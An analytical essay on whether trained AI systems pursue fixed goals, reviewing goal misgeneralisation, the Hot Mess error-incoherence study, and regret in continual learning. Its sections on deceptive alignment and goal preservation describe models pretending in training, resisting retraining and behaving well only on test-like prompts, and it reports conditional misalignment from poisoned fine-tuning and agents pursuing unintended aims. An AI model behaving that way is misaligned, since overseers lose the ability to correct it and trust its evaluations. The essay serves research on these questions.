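| Right-hand end (training) | Go right | 1 | 1 |
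| Right-hand end (training) | Go left | 0 | 0 |
| Left-hand end (new) | Go right | 0 | 1 |
| Left-hand end (new) | Go left | 1 | 0 |

Training uses only the first two rows, where the scores are the same. If the designers had instead rewarded the agent for reaching the right-hand end, every update would have been identical, given the same starting weights and random choices. Adding more levels of this kind would not change that. Something besides the rewards, such as the network's layout or starting weights, must therefore help determine which objective the finished agent appears to serve.

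Friedl and colleagues define this ambiguity in general and apply it to honesty. If human graders are always right during training, a model that tells the truth earns the same scores as one that predicts what the graders will say. The two models behave differently only when the graders start to make mistakes, which is when honesty would be most useful.

*Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) describes a language-model version of the moved-coin experiment. The correct answer to every training question was option A, so a model could get them all right by always choosing A, and the trained model chose by position. In an earlier experiment that the paper cites, the answer to every example in the prompt was A. Models then wrote reasoning that justified A without mentioning the pattern, and accuracy fell by up to 36%.

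More varied data can separate two particular objectives, as the 2% result in CoinRun shows, but designers have to think of the difference first. Shah and colleagues imagine an assistant that learned to arrange Alice's social life before the COVID-19 pandemic, when she liked to meet friends in restaurants. Nothing in its training distinguishes "where Alice prefers" from "in a restaurant". Even data that do distinguish the objectives may not be enough. The agent with the shields had the relevant information, because it sometimes ate apples and never received a reward for a shield, but its mistake reduced its reward only slightly while monsters were around.

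### Three readings of the same behaviour

When the CoinRun agent runs past the coin, it may have a fixed but wrong objective, such as reaching the right-hand end. It may instead have a collection of habits, such as running right on clear ground and jumping at obstacles. Or it may be trying to get the coin but able to recognise it only beside a wall, which would be a failure of capability.

Alex Turner's 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* supports the second reading. Turner points out that reward changes an agent's weights, strengthening whatever led to the reward. This doesn't mean the agent wants reward, or even represents it. He calls an agent a "reward optimizer" only if it reliably prefers reward without the task to the task without reward. An agent trained to eat pizza, for instance, would have to prefer reward without pizza to pizza without reward. An agent that relied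 on habits that worked in training would pass every training test without being a reward optimizer.

Turner later limited the essay's claim to a family of methods that includes PPO, which was used to train the CoinRun agents. The online question *when is reward ever the optimization target* records the writer gwern's objection that reward is the target for a broad range of other algorithms. The objection is plausible for a program that predicts future rewards and searches for the actions that will earn the most. *two notions of a goal target states vs success metrics* distinguishes the states an agent aims for from the measure used to give it feedback. Once a model is frozen, that measure no longer affects it.

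Results from CoinRun give some evidence against a single objective shared by the whole training system. PPO trains a "critic", which estimates future reward, alongside an "actor", which chooses the moves. The critic gave its highest values to positions beside the end wall, whether or not a coin was there. Langosco and colleagues then made the wall permeable, and the actor ran straight through it in all 114 trials in which it reached the wall. So the critic had learned to assign high value to being near the wall, while the actor had learned to move right. This doesn't rule out a fixed objective in the actor, because the critic doesn't affect the moves once training is over.

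A further test could distinguish all three readings. Researchers would put the coin at the left of a level where the agent can reach the right-hand end only by going left first. An agent whose objective is to reach the end should find the way round, while one with a habit of running right should get stuck. The researchers would then change the scenery. An agent with a fixed objective should still head for the same place, but habits may depend on the scenery. Finally, they would briefly tune the agent on levels that teach it to recognise the coin anywhere without rewarding it for going there. If the agent was only failing to recognise the coin, it should now collect it.

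The last step must omit the reward, because rewarding the agent for reaching coins could give it a new objective. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) gives a related reason to separate knowledge from goals. Correcting an agent's faulty model of what its actions do should improve its behaviour, but if the agent is planning towards the wrong goal, the correction may make things worse by helping it reach that goal more efficiently.

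### Stable preferences in mazes

The best evidence for a stable objective comes from Brown and Young's *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026). They trained 108 agents to reach an object of a certain colour and shape in a maze, then trained most of them on a second goal, usually a different object. Afterwards, they tested each agent on every pair of 24 objects, in 100 mazes per pair. Some of the objects had colours and shapes the agent had never seen.

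For each agent, Brown and Young gave every object a single score $s$ and assumed that the agent would choose object $a$ over object $b$ with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_a-s_b)}}$$

If one object's score is one point higher than another's, the agent has a 73% chance of choosing it. An agent that preferred crosses to rings, rings to diamonds and diamonds to crosses would not fit any set of scores. But scores calculated from three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted which object the trained agent would choose more often in 89.7% of the remaining pairs, even though nothing in training had required this consistency.

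Shape usually mattered more than colour. Features of the first goal kept some of their value after the second stage of training, even if the second goal didn't include them. If the two goals shared a feature, its value increased and the agent learned less about the new feature. Reversing the order of the stages could therefore change the result. An agent's preferences depended on its whole training history, not only on its latest reward.

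These results are better explained by fairly stable preferences than by random behaviour or simple incompetence. But all the tests used similar mazes with two objects, so they could not detect an agent that preferred crosses in mazes and rings everywhere else.

### Language models that change with the context

In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) deliberately built a model of the second kind. They fine-tuned a small language model, Gemma 3 1B, to answer multiple-choice questions as one of two characters. Alice answered correctly if the prompt began with "Distribution: A" and refused if it began with "Distribution: B". Bob did the opposite. The model learned to play each character about half the time.

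They then rewarded the model for correct answers, using only questions with the A label. It became Alice almost every time. Its accuracy rose from 0.40 to 0.63 under the A label but fell from 0.40 to zero under the B label. The drop can't be a loss of capability, since the model could still answer the same questions when they had the A label. Training under the B label selected Bob instead.

A simplified calculation shows why. Let character $i$ have weight $w_i$ and average reward $r_i$ in training, and let $\bar r=\sum_i w_i r_i$ be the average over characters. Each weight comes from an adjustable number $\eta_i$, with $w_i$ proportional to $e^{\eta_i}$, and gradient ascent changes it at the rate

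$$\frac{d\eta_i}{dt}=w_i(r_i-\bar r)$$

If Alice and Bob each start with weight 0.5, and Alice scores 0.6 on A questions while Bob scores 0, then the average reward $\bar r$ is 0.3. Alice's weight rises at a rate of 0.15 and Bob's falls at the same rate. Training makes Alice more common without changing how she behaves under the B label. If two characters tie for the highest reward and one starts more common, its lead grows. This may be one way training comes to favor one objective over another when the training data doesn't distinguish them.

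Barzdukas and colleagues built the switch in themselves, so their experiment shows that such models are possible, not that they are common. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), Dubiński, Betley and colleagues found a less direct case. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient, while the rest were harmless. The model gave no harmful or malicious answers to ordinary questions. It had not been trained to give bad advice about boredom, but when asked for ideas to relieve boredom on a fishing trip, it gave harmful or malicious answers 8.7% of the time, compared with none for a road trip.

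In another experiment, the researchers mixed insecure code with helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the mixture was insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of GPT-4o's answers to a standard set of questions were misaligned. The share rose to 25% when they told the model to format its answers as Python code. A developer who used only the standard questions would have missed this.

Context can also affect a goal that comes from the prompt. In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), recent language models mostly kept to the goal of maximizing a fictional hedge fund's profits when someone pressured them. But they often abandoned it if their context contained a record of a weaker model abandoning it.

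The one fixed objective that an observer could still assign to Alice, "answer A questions and refuse B questions", doesn't help predict Alice's behavior in contexts the observer hasn't already included. The same is true of the objective invented for the bottle cap.

### Deceptive alignment and goal preservation

A deceptively aligned model behaves well in training only to protect its own objective. According to Hubinger and colleagues, such a model has to know that training may alter it, expect that threat to end, and care about what happens after the current update. Shah and colleagues compare this kind of model with one that does what its designers want. Both behave the same way in training, so their training scores don't differ.

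This argument depends on the model's objective lasting. Suppose that the model loses 1 point on its own objective by behaving well in each of 20 training cases, and that it could gain 100 points after release if it still had the same objective. Let $p$ be the chance that it keeps that objective. Pretending is worthwhile only if $100p>20$, so $p$ has to exceed 0.2. A model whose objective changes with every new kind of task would have little reason to pretend.

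Shah and colleagues imagine a programming assistant whose goal is to get people to click "merge" on its code. At first, the best way to get clicks is to write useful code. As the assistant learns more about the world, it finds that it can steal money and bribe people instead. They consider the story implausible as written. It assumes that the assistant keeps the same goal while everything it knows about clicks changes.

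A model could pass its tests and then misbehave in real use without having a long-term objective. It may have one habit of working properly when a prompt looks like a test and another of misbehaving when a prompt looks like real use. Barzdukas and colleagues suggest that further training on test-like tasks might then teach the model only to recognise them better. So evidence for context-dependent habits weakens the case for long-term scheming but doesn't make a clean test result much more reassuring.

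The argument for goal preservation is that a system with almost any objective has a reason to keep that objective. Suppose a robot collects red things and expects to find 10 a day. If its owners retrained it to collect blue things, it would pick up only 1 red thing a day, by accident. That is 9 fewer a day, so its current objective gives it a reason to resist retraining. Steve Omohundro made an argument of this kind in 2008. The argument assumes that the robot cares how many red things it will collect in future. A robot that only picks up red things out of habit when it sees them has no such reason to resist.

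### Why assume a fixed goal?

In the 2022 post "why assume AGIs will optimize for fixed goals?", the blogger nostalgebraist questions an assumption common in writing about AGI (artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with roughly human breadth of ability). The assumption is that the system has one final goal, which all its abilities serve and its own thinking never changes. Nostalgebraist calls such a system a "wrapper-mind". People are the most general intelligences we know, and they don't seem to work this way, since they often revise what they want as they learn and reflect.

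One reply is that an agent with shifting goals will waste resources. Suppose an agent prefers a red token one day and a blue token the next, alternating daily. A trader who charges a penny per swap can exchange the same two tokens with it indefinitely, and after a year the agent will have paid £3.65. The designer of a capable agent would want to remove this weakness, and so would an agent able to redesign itself.

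But the agent got the colour it wanted every day, so calling the pennies a waste assumes that it should have wanted one colour all along. One could also say that its goal never changed, because it always wanted red on Mondays and blue on Tuesdays. Coherence alone is not enough to choose between these descriptions. The same problem arises in practice with Brown and Young's agents, whose choices were fairly consistent when tested, although a second stage of training could change their preferences.

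Goal preservation is a better reply because it explains why a goal might stop changing. If one of a system's several drives concerns the distant future, the system has a reason to prevent later changes to its goals, and it might act on that reason if it could edit itself. The reply is convincing for such a system, but it doesn't show that training will produce a drive of this kind or that the drive would outweigh the others.

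### From optimal policies to retargetable ones

On the podcast AXRP in 2021, Turner also criticized reasoning about AI as if it maximized an objective, calling this an "unnatural or improper frame" for producing the kind of AI we want. A system whose rule is to find the best outcome compares everything it could bring about, including outcomes its designers never considered.

His own paper of that year, "Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power", had used optimal policies to argue that most goals favour keeping options open. For example, suppose an agent comes to a fork. The left path leads to one outcome, such as being switched off, and the right path leads to a choice of three. If the four outcomes have different values, there are 24 ways to rank them. The best outcome is on the right in 18 of these rankings, so an optimal agent goes right for three quarters of the possible goals.

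The theorem is about optimal agents, and trained agents are rarely optimal, so it seems to tell us little about them. In 2022, Turner and Prasad Tadepalli replaced optimality with retargetability, roughly the property, from the Game of Life discussion, that a small change can give a system a different target. An agent that always chose the *worst* outcome would also go right in 18 of the 24 cases. Whenever an assignment of values sends it left, swapping the value on the left with any of the three on the right sends it right, so three assignments send it right for each one that sends it left. The argument fails for an agent that goes left whatever the values are.

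This is an improvement because it covers bad decision-makers as well as good ones and doesn't require one objective to persist across environments. But it counts possible goals equally, and engineers don't pick training rewards at random. The rewards they choose could all fall in the quarter of cases where the agent accepts being switched off. The theorem also doesn't show whether an agent that goes right at this fork will do the same at the next.

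### The argument from Goodhart's law

Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, attack a more basic belief, that training produces a model which actually satisfies its objective. They call this the Objective Satisfaction Assumption. Let $L(f)$ be the average loss of a model $f$ on the cases it will meet in use, and let $f^*$ be the best of all possible models. The trained model $\hat f$ falls short by

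$$L(\hat f)-L(f^*)=\underbrace{L(\hat f)-L(\tilde f)}_{\text{optimization error}}+\underbrace{L(\tilde f)-L(f_\Theta)}_{\text{estimation error}}+\underbrace{L(f_\Theta)-L(f^*)}_{\text{approximation error}}$$

where $f_\Theta$ is the best model the network can represent and $\tilde f$ is the one that does best on the training data.

The model described earlier has to give one number for every input, when the right answer is 0 in 80% of cases and 10 in the rest. The best number is 2, with an average squared error of 16. A model that could tell the two kinds of input apart would have no error, so the approximation error is 16. If 30% of the training examples happen to have the answer 10, the best number for those examples is 3, which has an average squared error of 17 in use. The estimation error is therefore 1. If training starts at 0 and stops at 2.8, the average squared error in use is 16.64,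 so the optimization error is 16.64 − 17 = −0.36.

Maier and colleagues state that none of the three errors can be negative, but this example shows that the last one can be. Their main conclusion still holds because the total is never negative and in practice is almost never zero.

They consider estimation error the most important of the three because it changes the objective itself. A network that learned to recognise insects photographed against leaves may fail on other backgrounds. Even with more data of the same kind, many models will fit equally well, as in the table of coins. They also argue that developers cannot write down exactly what they want, so even a model that satisfied its objective would be aiming at a substitute for what they want.

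Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good guide once people or machines optimize for it. Suppose a news site makes its headlines more sensational, and let $x$ be the level of sensationalism. Clicks rise in proportion to $x$, while the benefit to readers is $x-x^2/10$. The benefit rises with clicks until $x=5$, then falls, and beyond $x=10$ readers would be better off without the site. Maier and colleagues argue that such a fall, continuing without limit, is plausibly the default for general-purpose AI under strong optimization, and that nobody can locate the turning point in advance. They conclude that such systems need a principled limit on optimization.

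The argument's first step is correct and supports Turner's point that a reward is not automatically a trained system's goal, but it goes only a little way towards the conclusion. A model fails the Objective Satisfaction Assumption whether it misclassifies one picture in a million or all of them, so the failure alone doesn't show how far the model is from satisfying its training objective or whether that gap will grow. For the gap to lead to a loss of control, something has to keep widening it. Developers could do so by continuing to train against a flawed measure. If the model itself is supposed to widen the gap, the argument again needs an objective that the model pursues across many situations, and an imperfect fit to the training objective is not evidence of one.

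## Do language models behave as optimizers over long tasks?

Even if a language model has an objective, it may not pursue that objective reliably over hundreds of steps. It may fail by working steadily towards the wrong result, or by making mistakes that don't consistently lead towards any one result. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of several models' error was consistent between attempts. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the larger the inconsistent share became. Hägele and colleagues take this as evidence that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the pursuit of a goal nobody trained for.

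They also claim that before reinforcement learning, language models are "dynamical systems, but not optimizers". A dynamical system is anything whose state changes over time according to a rule, such as a pendulum, or a language model that keeps adding tokens to a text. But an optimizer can also be a dynamical system. Gradient descent is one, and so is every optimizing system in Flint's sense. The main experiments also can't test the claim, because they used reasoning models, which had already been through reinforcement learning. They can only show how consistently such models reach a given target.

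### Consistent and inconsistent error

Suppose the right answer to a question is 10, and three systems answer it many times.

| Answers | Average answer | Squared bias | Variance | Mean squared error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 12 | 12 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 8 or 12, equally often | 10 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| 11 or 13, equally often | 12 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 0.2 |

The bias is the distance between the average answer and the right one, and the variance measures how much the answers scatter around their own average. Squared bias and variance add up to the mean squared error. Error-incoherence is the variance's share of that total, added up over all the questions $i$ in a set:

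$$\text{error-incoherence}=\frac{\sum_i \text{variance}_i}{\sum_i\left(\text{bias}_i^2+\text{variance}_i\right)}$$

A system that answered 9.9 or 10.1 would have a tiny error but still an error-incoherence of 1.

Statisticians usually calculate bias and variance by training a model several times. Hägele and colleagues instead asked one trained model the same question repeatedly. Its answers could differ because a language model picks its tokens partly at random and, in the multiple-choice tests, because the worked examples in the prompt changed. For those tests, they used a version of the bias-variance formula that compares probabilities.

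In the coding tasks, unit tests check the agent's program, and each test scores 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. If a test passes with probability $p$, the squared bias is $(1-p)^2$ and the variance is $p(1-p)$, which add up to $1-p$. The error-incoherence of a single test is the variance's share of that total, which equals $p$, the test's pass rate. For a whole task, it is the chance that a failure picked at random would be a pass on another attempt. An agent that always passes the same half of the tests has an error-incoherence of 0, while one that passes every test half the time has an error-incoherence of 0.5, although both pass half the tests on average.

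A test that fails on every attempt adds nothing to the variance, even if the agent's program is wrong in a different way each time. An agent that never passed any test would therefore count as perfectly consistent.

### Longer attempts and less consistent errors

Hägele and colleagues mainly tested Anthropic's Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family, all from 2025. The tests included multiple-choice questions from GPQA (difficult science) and MMLU (general knowledge), 500 software problems from SWE-bench, and safety questions, for example about being disconnected. They collected at least 30 attempts at each question. In one version of the multiple-choice tests, the frontier models could give a probability for each option, so an unsure model could express the same uncertainty on every attempt instead of guessing different answers.

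Hägele and colleagues sorted the questions by how long a model reasoned about them on average, or by how many actions it took. Error-incoherence rose with length in every kind of task they tested. On one question about being disconnected, Sonnet 4 switched between two answers on almost every attempt, but the researchers chose this example because its variance was among the highest.

Harder questions take longer, so difficulty could explain the trend. To check this, the attempts at each GPQA question and SWE-bench task were divided into those above and below its median length. The longer attempts had much higher error-incoherence, even though the two groups had similar scores.

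This still doesn't show that longer reasoning makes a model less consistent. One critic suggested that long arguments can make more of the options look plausible than short ones can. Suppose the only convincing two-line argument supports option B, but someone could write a convincing page in favour of any option. Any model would then give the same answer in its short attempts but different answers in its long ones. It could also be that a model reasons for longer on attempts where its reasoning has already gone wrong.

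A more informative test is to make a model reason for longer, which users can do by raising its "reasoning budget". When Hägele and colleagues did this on GPQA, accuracy improved and error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. Length therefore seems to be largely a symptom of some other problem in long attempts. The researchers suggest that a bigger budget may help a model backtrack and correct itself, but the models' developers don't publish how these budgets work.

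Averaging several attempts had a clearer effect. o4-mini answered each GPQA question 320 times, and the answers were averaged in groups of up to 32. The variance fell in inverse proportion to the group size, while the bias stayed the same. For a system with a squared bias of 1 and a variance of 4, averaging four attempts would reduce the variance to 1 and error-incoherence from 0.8 to 0.5. An agent acting in the world can rarely do this, because actions such as deleting a database can't be repeated and averaged.

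### Whether larger models are more consistent

Larger Qwen3 models had lower error-incoherence than smaller ones on the MMLU questions that needed the least reasoning. On the questions that needed the most, error-incoherence stayed level or rose with model size, though the trend was noisy.

Larger models made smaller errors in both groups. On the hardest questions, though, their variance fell more slowly than their bias. If squared bias drops from 4 to 1 while variance drops from 4 to 2, the total error falls from 8 to 3 but error-incoherence rises from 0.5 to about 0.67. A model can therefore get closer to the right answers and still score worse on this measure.

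In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, the blogger RobertM accuses the paper of selective emphasis. According to the paper's abstract, larger models are more incoherent "in several settings", but he points out that in another model family, Gemma3, error-incoherence fell with size in four of the five groups of questions. One co-author replied that the relationship is complex and that greater intelligence does not consistently make errors more coherent. This is a fair summary of the results, but a weaker claim than the abstract suggests. RobertM accepts that the paper could have honestly reported the finding about length.

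In reply, the author also cited a survey as evidence for the trend. Four people listed 60 entities, including AI models, animals, famous humans and institutions. Five others ranked them by intelligence and another six by coherence, and the entities ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent. The survey measures opinions, and a commenter under RobertM's post noted that its question about coherence combined different ideas. It asked both how well a single fixed goal explains an entity's behaviour and how far the entity avoids undermining itself. A thermostat does well on the first because it has only one thing to do, while a large company may pursue dozens of goals and still pursue each skilfully.

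### Training a network to imitate an optimizer

Hägele and colleagues also trained small transformers, with between 47,000 and 5 million parameters, to imitate an optimizer. They describe this as an attempt to train a mesa-optimizer, though a network can predict an optimizer's next step without searching or representing an objective. The function to minimise was a quadratic,

$$f(x)=\tfrac12(x-b)^{\top}A(x-b)$$

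which is a four-dimensional bowl with its lowest point at $b$. The matrix $A$ makes it curve 50 times as sharply in one direction as in another. A hand-written program descended from 20,000 random starting points, always moving a distance of 0.005 in the steepest downhill direction. The transformers learned to predict each move, written out in digits, from the current position. In the test, they started from 4,096 points and made 2,048 moves in a row, each from wherever their previous move had taken them.

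The larger transformers followed the program's path for longer and finished closer to the bottom. As size increased, bias fell much faster than variance, so error-incoherence rose. Hägele and colleagues conclude that models learn the right objective faster than they learn to pursue it reliably over many steps.

RobertM objects that a small transformer's bias comes from a lack of ability. On this view, a model that stalls halfway down the bowl isn't pursuing a different objective, so the fall in bias is little evidence about misaligned goals. A commenter replies that the result is still some evidence that models learn the target before they become good optimizers, and that the open question is how strong it is.

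The measure of variance is also a problem, because all the variance must come from differences between starting points. The transformers always chose their most probable output, so a second run from the same point would have ended in the same place. In a one-dimensional bowl with its lowest point at 0, for example, moves of 0.005 starting from 0.012 lead to 0.007, 0.002, −0.003, back to 0.002, and so on forever. Starting from −0.012, they lead to the mirror images of these points. The average finishing point is exactly 0, so there is no bias, and all of the small remaining error is variance.

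If the starting points lie evenly around the bottom, the hand-written optimizer therefore has an error-incoherence of 1, and so would a perfect imitation of it. Error-incoherence may rise with size partly because larger transformers are better at the task. The transformers still made avoidable errors over long runs, but in this experiment even an excellent optimizer can have high error-incoherence.

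### Are optimizers vanishingly rare?

Hägele and colleagues expect inconsistent failures because, they argue, systems that optimize a fixed loss have measure zero among all dynamical systems. A set has measure zero if a random choice has no chance of landing in it, just as a dart has no chance of hitting a line with no width. They don't prove their claim or say how to choose a dynamical system at random.

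A simple family of systems shows what the claim could mean. Let a number $x$ change at each step by the rule

$$x\leftarrow ax+c$$

If $a$ lies between −1 and 1, then $x$ approaches $c/(1-a)$ from any starting point. It approaches 0 only if $c$ is exactly 0. If we choose $a$ at random between −2 and 2, and $c$ at random between −1 and 1, the chance that $c$ is exactly 0 is zero, so the systems that minimise the distance to 0 have measure zero.

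But 5% of the systems settle within 0.1 of 0. And if the fixed loss can be the distance to any point, not just to 0, then half of the systems minimise such a loss, because half of the possible values of $a$ lie between −1 and 1. The claim therefore fails in this family if we count approximate optimizers, or if we don't name the target in advance. Approximate optimizers are the ones that matter, since trained models are almost never exactly optimal.

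A weaker claim about rarity may still hold. If a system had ten such numbers, each with an independent 5% chance of settling near its target, the chance that all ten would do so would be about 1 in 10 trillion. The paper's accompanying blog post similarly says that the number of constraints needed for steady progress towards a goal often grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

Even then, we can't infer much from rarity about what training will produce, because training doesn't draw systems at random. Suppose we start with $a=0.5$ and $c=0.8$, so that $x$ settles at 1.6. We then adjust $c$ by gradient descent to minimize the squared distance between the settling point and 0. With a learning rate of 0.05, each step multiplies $c$ by 0.6, and after six steps $x$ settles within 0.1 of 0. The same procedure would work from any other starting value of $c$, however rare the good values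 were.

RobertM makes this objection by quoting an answer from the language model Claude Opus 4.5. According to the answer, the set of systems that produce grammatical English also has measure zero, yet language models plainly produce it. One of the paper's authors agreed and replied that this was the point, since developers have to work hard for nearly every useful property. But if the argument applies equally to grammar, arithmetic and optimization, it gives no special reason to expect optimization to fail. Whether it fails depends on how hard developers train for it, and RobertM notes that AI companies are working hard to build systems that can solve difficult problems over long periods.

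The author answered that the companies are trying to reduce the total error and put little pressure on how it divides into bias and variance. This is a reasonable defence of measuring the division, and it no longer relies on optimizers being rare.

### What a high score rules out

The first version of *The Hot Mess of AI* called its measure "incoherence", which RobertM calls extremely misleading because in ordinary English an incoherent agent cannot pursue anything effectively. A powerful model that makes very few errors, nearly all of them random, would get a high incoherence score, and he asks why that should reassure anyone. A co-author agreed that the word had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. The revised paper uses "error-incoherence", though the abstract on the ICLR conference website still uses "incoherence".

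An author replied that a model with a high score seems safer than one with a low score. If the high-scoring model pursues a goal that nobody trained it for, that goal is less likely to be the same across copies of the model or from one day to the next.

RobertM complains that the paper assumes away deceptively aligned models. The author answers that such a model would show up as bias, because it would consistently bring about an outcome its developers did not want. This reply works only if the measured errors are typical of the errors that matter. The model would show that bias once it stopped pretending to be aligned, but during the test it might pass a given check 95% of the time and fail at random otherwise. Its error-incoherence on that check would then be 0.95, the same as an honest model's with the same pass rate.

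### No goal, or a different goal each time?

A high error-incoherence score can also come from two different kinds of system. Suppose the target is still 10, and a faulty calculator randomly adds or subtracts 2 each time it answers. A second program tosses a coin at the start of each run to choose 8 or 12, then works towards that number and corrects anything that disturbs it. Over many runs with one answer each, both have an error-incoherence of 1. But during any single run, only the program with the coin is an optimizing system in Flint's sense.

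Taking more answers from each run would distinguish the calculator from the program with the coin. If each run produced ten answers, the calculator's would vary within a run, and its run averages would have a variance of only 0.4. The program with the coin would give the same answer ten times, so its run averages would have a variance of 4. An experimenter could also push the answer away from its current value and see whether it returned. One of the paper's authors listed consistency within a single transcript among the kinds of coherence they had not studied.

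A language model that writes a plan at the start of a task can reread it at every later step, so its goal could last for the whole task and still differ between attempts. A commenter doubted that a capable system could work like the program with the coin, because if it chose its objective at random and then lost track of the choice, it would choose again the next day and get nowhere. This is a good point about systems that keep no record of their choice.

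Another commenter pointed out that randomness can be the best strategy. Against a skilled opponent at rock, paper, scissors, a player should choose at random, with each option equally likely, so the player's moves will have high variance across games.

Another critic thinks that error-incoherence combines different kinds of failure. An agent may lose track of something it read much earlier, never look for information it needed, or have all the information and still choose badly because of its values. The critic proposes rerunning the failed cases with the important information repeated just before the agent decides. If this doesn't help, the next step is to give the agent a way to ask for more information. Failures that remain after both changes would point to the model's values.

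The critic predicts that forgetting explains most of the rise with length, but has reported no results. The experiment would be worth running because it would help show whether these models act as optimizers. If reminding the models of their goal fixed most failures, that would suggest they can work towards a goal but forget it during long tasks. Hägele and colleagues' measure can't distinguish a model that forgets its goal from one that has no goal.

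### Errors that stay the same

Agents can also fail consistently on long tasks. In *Confident and Wrong* (2026), coding agents based on Claude, GPT-5, Gemini and Llama 4 attempted the same 50 tasks several times. Claude consistently solved 27, but Llama 4 was consistently wrong on 33 and GPT-5 on 19. When an agent was consistently wrong on a task, its code changes were far more alike across attempts than on tasks where its failures varied, so it kept arriving at the same wrong fix. An agent that took a similar number of steps each time was no more likely to write similar code.

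*Confident and Wrong* compares the code itself and doesn't test whether consistency falls as attempts get longer, so it doesn't repeat Hägele and colleagues' experiment. It shows that consistent errors are common in some coding agents, but such errors don't have to come from a wrong goal. On seven of the tasks, at least three of the four models went wrong, and the paper describes these tasks as shared traps of interpretation. Several models may misread the same bug report and then all try to do what they think is required.

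A badly chosen reward also causes consistent error. Hägele and colleagues divide bias into the gap between the model's average behaviour and its training objective, and the gap between that objective and what the developers intended. Suppose the intended answer is 10, training rewards 11, and the model's answers average 11.5. The reward accounts for 1 of the bias, and the model's imperfect training accounts for the other 0.5. Greater capability should reduce the 0.5 and the variance, but not the 1. A sufficiently capable model would answer 11 every time, with an error-incoherence of 0.

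Hägele and colleagues believe that their tasks had no serious problem of this kind, so their results don't show how often it happens. They worry that this part of the bias would dominate wherever the training objective is poorly specified, so they want more research on rewards. There is also evidence from actual use that agents' unintended behaviour can be organised. In August 2026, METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported that a large group of agents had jointly pursued an aim their developers did not intend.

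## Is a system that keeps learning optimizing or adapting?

If the optimum keeps moving, a learner can improve at every step without ever reaching it. Some reinforcement learning researchers think "adaptation" describes this better than "optimization". Their case is weaker if the learner has a fixed objective and only the optimum moves than if it never had an objective.

### Following a moving optimum

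Suppose the best prediction rises by $v$ at each step, and the learner then closes a fraction $r$ of the gap between its own prediction and the best one. If the gap is $g$ before the learner's update, then after the update and the next rise it is

$$g'=(1-r)\,g+v$$

The gap stops changing when $g=v/r$. The earlier model that outputs a single number, trained by gradient descent on squared error with a learning rate of 0.1, closes a fifth of the gap at each step. If the mean of the data rises by 0.1 per step, the gap settles at $0.1/0.2=0.5$. A model that starts at the optimum is 0.1 behind after the first rise, 0.18 after the second and about 0.45 after the tenth.

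A larger $r$ would shorten the lag, but a real learner sees noisy examples instead of the mean itself, and large steps make it follow the noise. If each step brings one example with a variance of 1, the average squared gap is

$$\left(\frac{v}{r}\right)^2+\frac{r}{2-r}$$

where the first term comes from the lag and the second from the noise. With $v=0.1$, this is 0.36 for $r=0.2$ and 1.01 for $r=1$. The lowest possible value is about 0.29, at $r\approx0.31$, so even a well-tuned learner of this kind stays some way from the optimum.

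If the mean stopped rising, the learner would do best to shrink its steps gradually towards zero. But while the mean keeps rising, shrinking the steps makes the learner fall behind. A learner that averages all its past examples equally takes ever smaller steps, and after 100 steps it is about 5 behind the mean and the gap is still growing.

### Static and dynamic regret

Regret compares a learner's losses with those of some alternative, and the choice of alternative matters a great deal when the optimum moves. Let $x_t$ be the learner's choice at step $t$ and $\ell_t$ the loss function at that step. Static regret uses the best single choice for the whole period:

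$$\sum_t \ell_t(x_t)-\min_x\sum_t \ell_t(x)$$

Dynamic regret uses the best choice at each step:

$$\sum_t \ell_t(x_t)-\sum_t\min_x \ell_t(x)$$

Suppose the right answer alternates between +1 and −1, and the loss is squared error. A system that always answers 0 has a loss of 1 per step. No other constant answer does better over an even number of steps, so the system's static regret is zero. But the best answer at each step has zero loss, so its dynamic regret is 1 per step.

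Continuing to learn can make things worse here. A learner that closes a fifth of the gap at each step ends up moving between about +0.11 and −0.11, always on the wrong side, and its loss is about 1.23 per step. In the rising-mean example, the same learner does far better than any constant. Over 100 steps, the best constant has an average squared gap of 8.3, while the learner's squared gap settles at 0.25 without noise, so its static regret is well below zero.

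Dynamic regret can also be high even when no better method is available. If a fair coin flip determines whether the correct answer at each step is +1 or −1, always answering 0 is the best any learner can do, yet this method's dynamic regret still averages 1 per step.

### When worse results don't call for a new decision

The same caution applies to a deployed system. Its results may get worse because the task has become harder, even if no other choice would do better. This happened in the earlier example, where the data kept a mean of 2 but became more spread out.

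The best output can also change while a model's error stays the same. Suppose the data start with a mean of 2 and a variance of 10, then move to a mean of 5 and a variance of 1. A model that always outputs 2 has an average squared error of 10 both before and after. Someone who watched only the error would see no change, although switching to 5 would now cut it to 1.

Zheng, Wiberg and Zhu (2026), in *Deciding When to Decide*, propose a test for exactly this. It asks whether a decision $z_0$ is still close to the best available under the new distribution $P_1$, which means estimating

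$$\Delta=\mathbb{E}_{P_1}[f(z_0;X,\theta)]-\min_z\mathbb{E}_{P_1}[f(z;X,\theta)]$$

Here $f$ is the loss from a decision in circumstances $X$, and $\theta$ records how much the decision maker cares about each of several aims. Mathematicians also call the minimizing decision an "optimizer", as do Zheng and colleagues. Because both terms are averages, the test doesn't penalise a decision for failing to predict a coin toss.

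Usually nobody has written $\theta$ down, so the method first infers it by finding the preferences under which the original decision was best for the original data. It then uses half of the new data to find a challenger, the decision that is now best under these preferences. It compares the old decision with the challenger on the other half, because using the same data for both steps would make the challenger look better than it is. The test indicates that a new decision is needed only if the old one is worse than the challenger by more than a chosen tolerance, after allowing for chance.

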